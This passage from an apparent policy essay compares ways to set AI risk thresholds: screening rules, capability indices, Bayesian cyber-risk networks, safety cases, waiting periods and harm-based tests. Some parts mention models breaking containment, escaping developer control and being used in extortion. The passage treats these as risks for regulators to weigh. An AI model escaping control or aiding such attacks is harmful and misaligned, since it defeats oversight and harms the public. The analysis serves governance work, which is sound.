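Many policies contain a "both" rule that is easy to overlook. If a company fully evaluates only the models that a first screen flags, a dangerous model has to set off both tests before anyone acts. With two of the tests above, this procedure misses 36% of dangerous models. The remedy is to set the screen's threshold much lower. If the screen flags 98% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones, the two tests together catch 78% of dangerous models and wrongly hold 4% of harmless ones, but the company has to fully evaluate many more models.

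Legislative proposals mix rules that require a developer to meet every threshold with rules that require it to meet only one. Anthropic's June 2026 framework for regulating frontier AI would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A heavily funded laboratory with few customers could therefore still be covered because of its research spending. A developer with $300 million in revenue and $800 million in research spending would be exempt, however capable its model.

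### Combining scores into an index

Another approach is to merge many tests into one number before drawing a line. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a formula from educational testing:

score(m, b) = σ(α(b) × (C(m) − D(b)))

Here C(m) is the capability of model m, D(b) is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α(b) is how sharply that benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. If α is 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%, so the first is three units more capable. Epoch fits all these values together to a large table of results. This lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, if the table has enough overlap.

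Epoch's index has no natural zero or unit. Epoch first scored GPT-5 at 2.7, then changed the scale and now scores it at 150. A rule with a threshold of 160 would also have to specify the version of the index.

A deeper objection is that equal steps on the index need not be equal steps in ability. This is the main point of *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. The size of the steps depends on the S-shaped curve, which Epoch chose by convention, and on the assumption that the same basic curve fits every benchmark. Benchmark designers also aim their tests at the models available at the time. If new tests cover a wider or narrower range of ability than old ones, progress can appear to slow down or speed up when it hasn't.

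Unequal spacing between an index's points matters little for a fixed capability threshold, which only requires the index to put models in the right order. Most indices do that fairly well. The spacing matters much more for a threshold on the speed of progress. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points one year and 19 the next, an apparent speed-up of 1.9 times. If points at the top of the scale represent 20% less ability than points lower down, the real speed-up is about 1.5 times. METR's estimate uses an index of this kind, so it could be too high or too low for reasons that its uncertainty interval doesn't cover.

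An index also lets low scores cancel out high ones. Suppose an agency averages three tests and sets the threshold at 55. A model that scores 30 in coding, 30 in mathematics and 95 in biology averages 52 and falls below the threshold. A model that scores 60 on all three exceeds it, though it is much less useful to someone building a biological weapon. Epoch's method is more sophisticated than an average but has the same problem, because it is meant to summarise what the tests have in common. An agency worried about a specific danger should score it separately, as CDC did when it gave pandemic influenza one score for spread and another for severity.

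### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

A Bayesian network can help derive a threshold from a harm, and it can also take account of conflicting test results without reducing them to yes or no. The two tests above can illustrate this. Suppose analysts initially put the chance that a model can write expert-level exploits at 10%. They also estimate that an attack succeeds 50% of the time if the model has that ability and 5% of the time if it doesn't.

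| Test results | Chance that the model has the ability | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 10% | 10% |
| Both below the line | 0.5% | 5% |
| One above, one below | 16% | 12% |
| Both above the line | 88% | 44% |

An "either" rule treats the last two rows alike, and a "both" rule treats the middle two alike. According to the network, one alarm and one clear result should leave people only slightly more worried than before. The network can also represent correlated errors. For example, an analyst could add a weak harness as a possible cause of low scores on both tests, which would make two low scores less reassuring.

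*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends filling such a network with benchmark scores, attacks by hired testers, records of real intrusions and expert opinion. Analysts can weight each expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observed cases, and reduce its influence as real cases accumulate. They can also vary one input at a time to find which ability would raise the risk most if it improved. The paper proposes checking the network against real incidents. In 2025, for example, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. A useful network should have rated such a campaign as likely when given only the data available beforehand.

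The paper's comparisons with shipping and the chemical industry only partly support the method. Serious accidents are rare in those industries too, but a ship's design does not change every few months. The paper acknowledges that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce and that security companies may exaggerate threats that help them sell products. Someone also has to revise the network's structure as attackers change their methods. In the small example, most of the final figure comes from the assumed 50% and 5%, which neither test measures.

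### Safety cases

A developer can also make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of argument. A developer might argue that its model can't cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from causing one, or that it can be trusted despite its abilities. Only the first argument depends mainly on a capability measurement. A very capable model could therefore pass even when a threshold on its test score would stop it or call for further safeguards.

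Reviewers may differ on whether such an argument is sound. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey, one of the main pieces of evidence, provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

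The review is good evidence for requiring an outside reader, since a company could have published the same argument without outside review and called it a safety case. But METR could only criticise the argument. A safety case works as a threshold only if someone has the power to reject it and the developer must then stop until it submits a better one.

### Waiting periods

Amodei has proposed a limit based on time, under which developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

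A waiting period has more effect when AI development is faster. Suppose each generation of models helps build the next, and AI shortens the process from 120 days to 30. The table uses 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range.

| Time to build the next generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 generations a year | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 30 days | 12.2 generations a year | 8.3 | 3.5 |

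This can work without anyone measuring the speed of progress. But the figures exaggerate the slowdown, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI also objects that Amodei's proposals would still allow progress to accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams.

A waiting period still requires some measurement, because someone has to decide which models must wait. Applying it to every new frontier model would avoid that decision but delay some minor updates. Inspectors would also need access to a company's internal records to check that its researchers had not used the model early. When the wait ends, the company may go ahead even if it has learned nothing about the model, unless another rule requires the model to pass a test first.

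### A test of harm

The draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress bases its threshold on the size of the potential harm. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

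This test is based on the harm the public wants to prevent, and it doesn't become obsolete when developers find a cheaper way to train a model. But evaluators would still have to infer the harm from tests of what the model can do. The threshold also puts numbers on the size of the harm, but not on how likely or how soon it must be. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths within a year. The possible harm is far above the threshold, but a judge would have to decide whether a 1% chance is "foreseeable" and whether a year is "imminent".

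Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, told critics that the figures came from existing California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. Mowshowitz, who quotes the reply in full, objects that the break-in at Hugging Face would not have met the test, because it killed nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage. This is a serious objection to using the test as the only trigger, but a weaker one to the bill as a whole, because Cimino says the draft separately requires companies to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

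The sums are also somewhat arbitrary. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* notes that in 2025 xAI set its own threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A harm test is most useful for deciding how strict the other thresholds should be. Using it to decide when to stop a particular model is likely to result in late action or a long court dispute.

### What the extra measures cost

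Using more evidence takes time. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people more than 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews. If AI is doubling the pace of progress, a verdict that takes three months to reach will be out of date by what used to be six months of progress.

More measures also leave more room for discretion. A company with five indicators can emphasise the one that suits it, and its explanation may sound reasonable each time. Honest analysts can do the same without noticing. The alternative analyses of the same index gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, some of which would put Anthropic clearly below its threshold and others clearly above.

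Developers also lose predictability. They can work out before training whether a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, but not what a panel will conclude from a safety case or what probability a network will produce after an analyst changes its structure. That uncertainty makes it harder to budget for safeguards and easier to challenge a decision as unfair.

Drafters can limit these drawbacks by choosing few measures and deciding how to combine them before anyone sees the results. An agency can publish its response to each of the eight possible patterns of results from three yes-or-no measures, but ten measures would produce 1,024 patterns.
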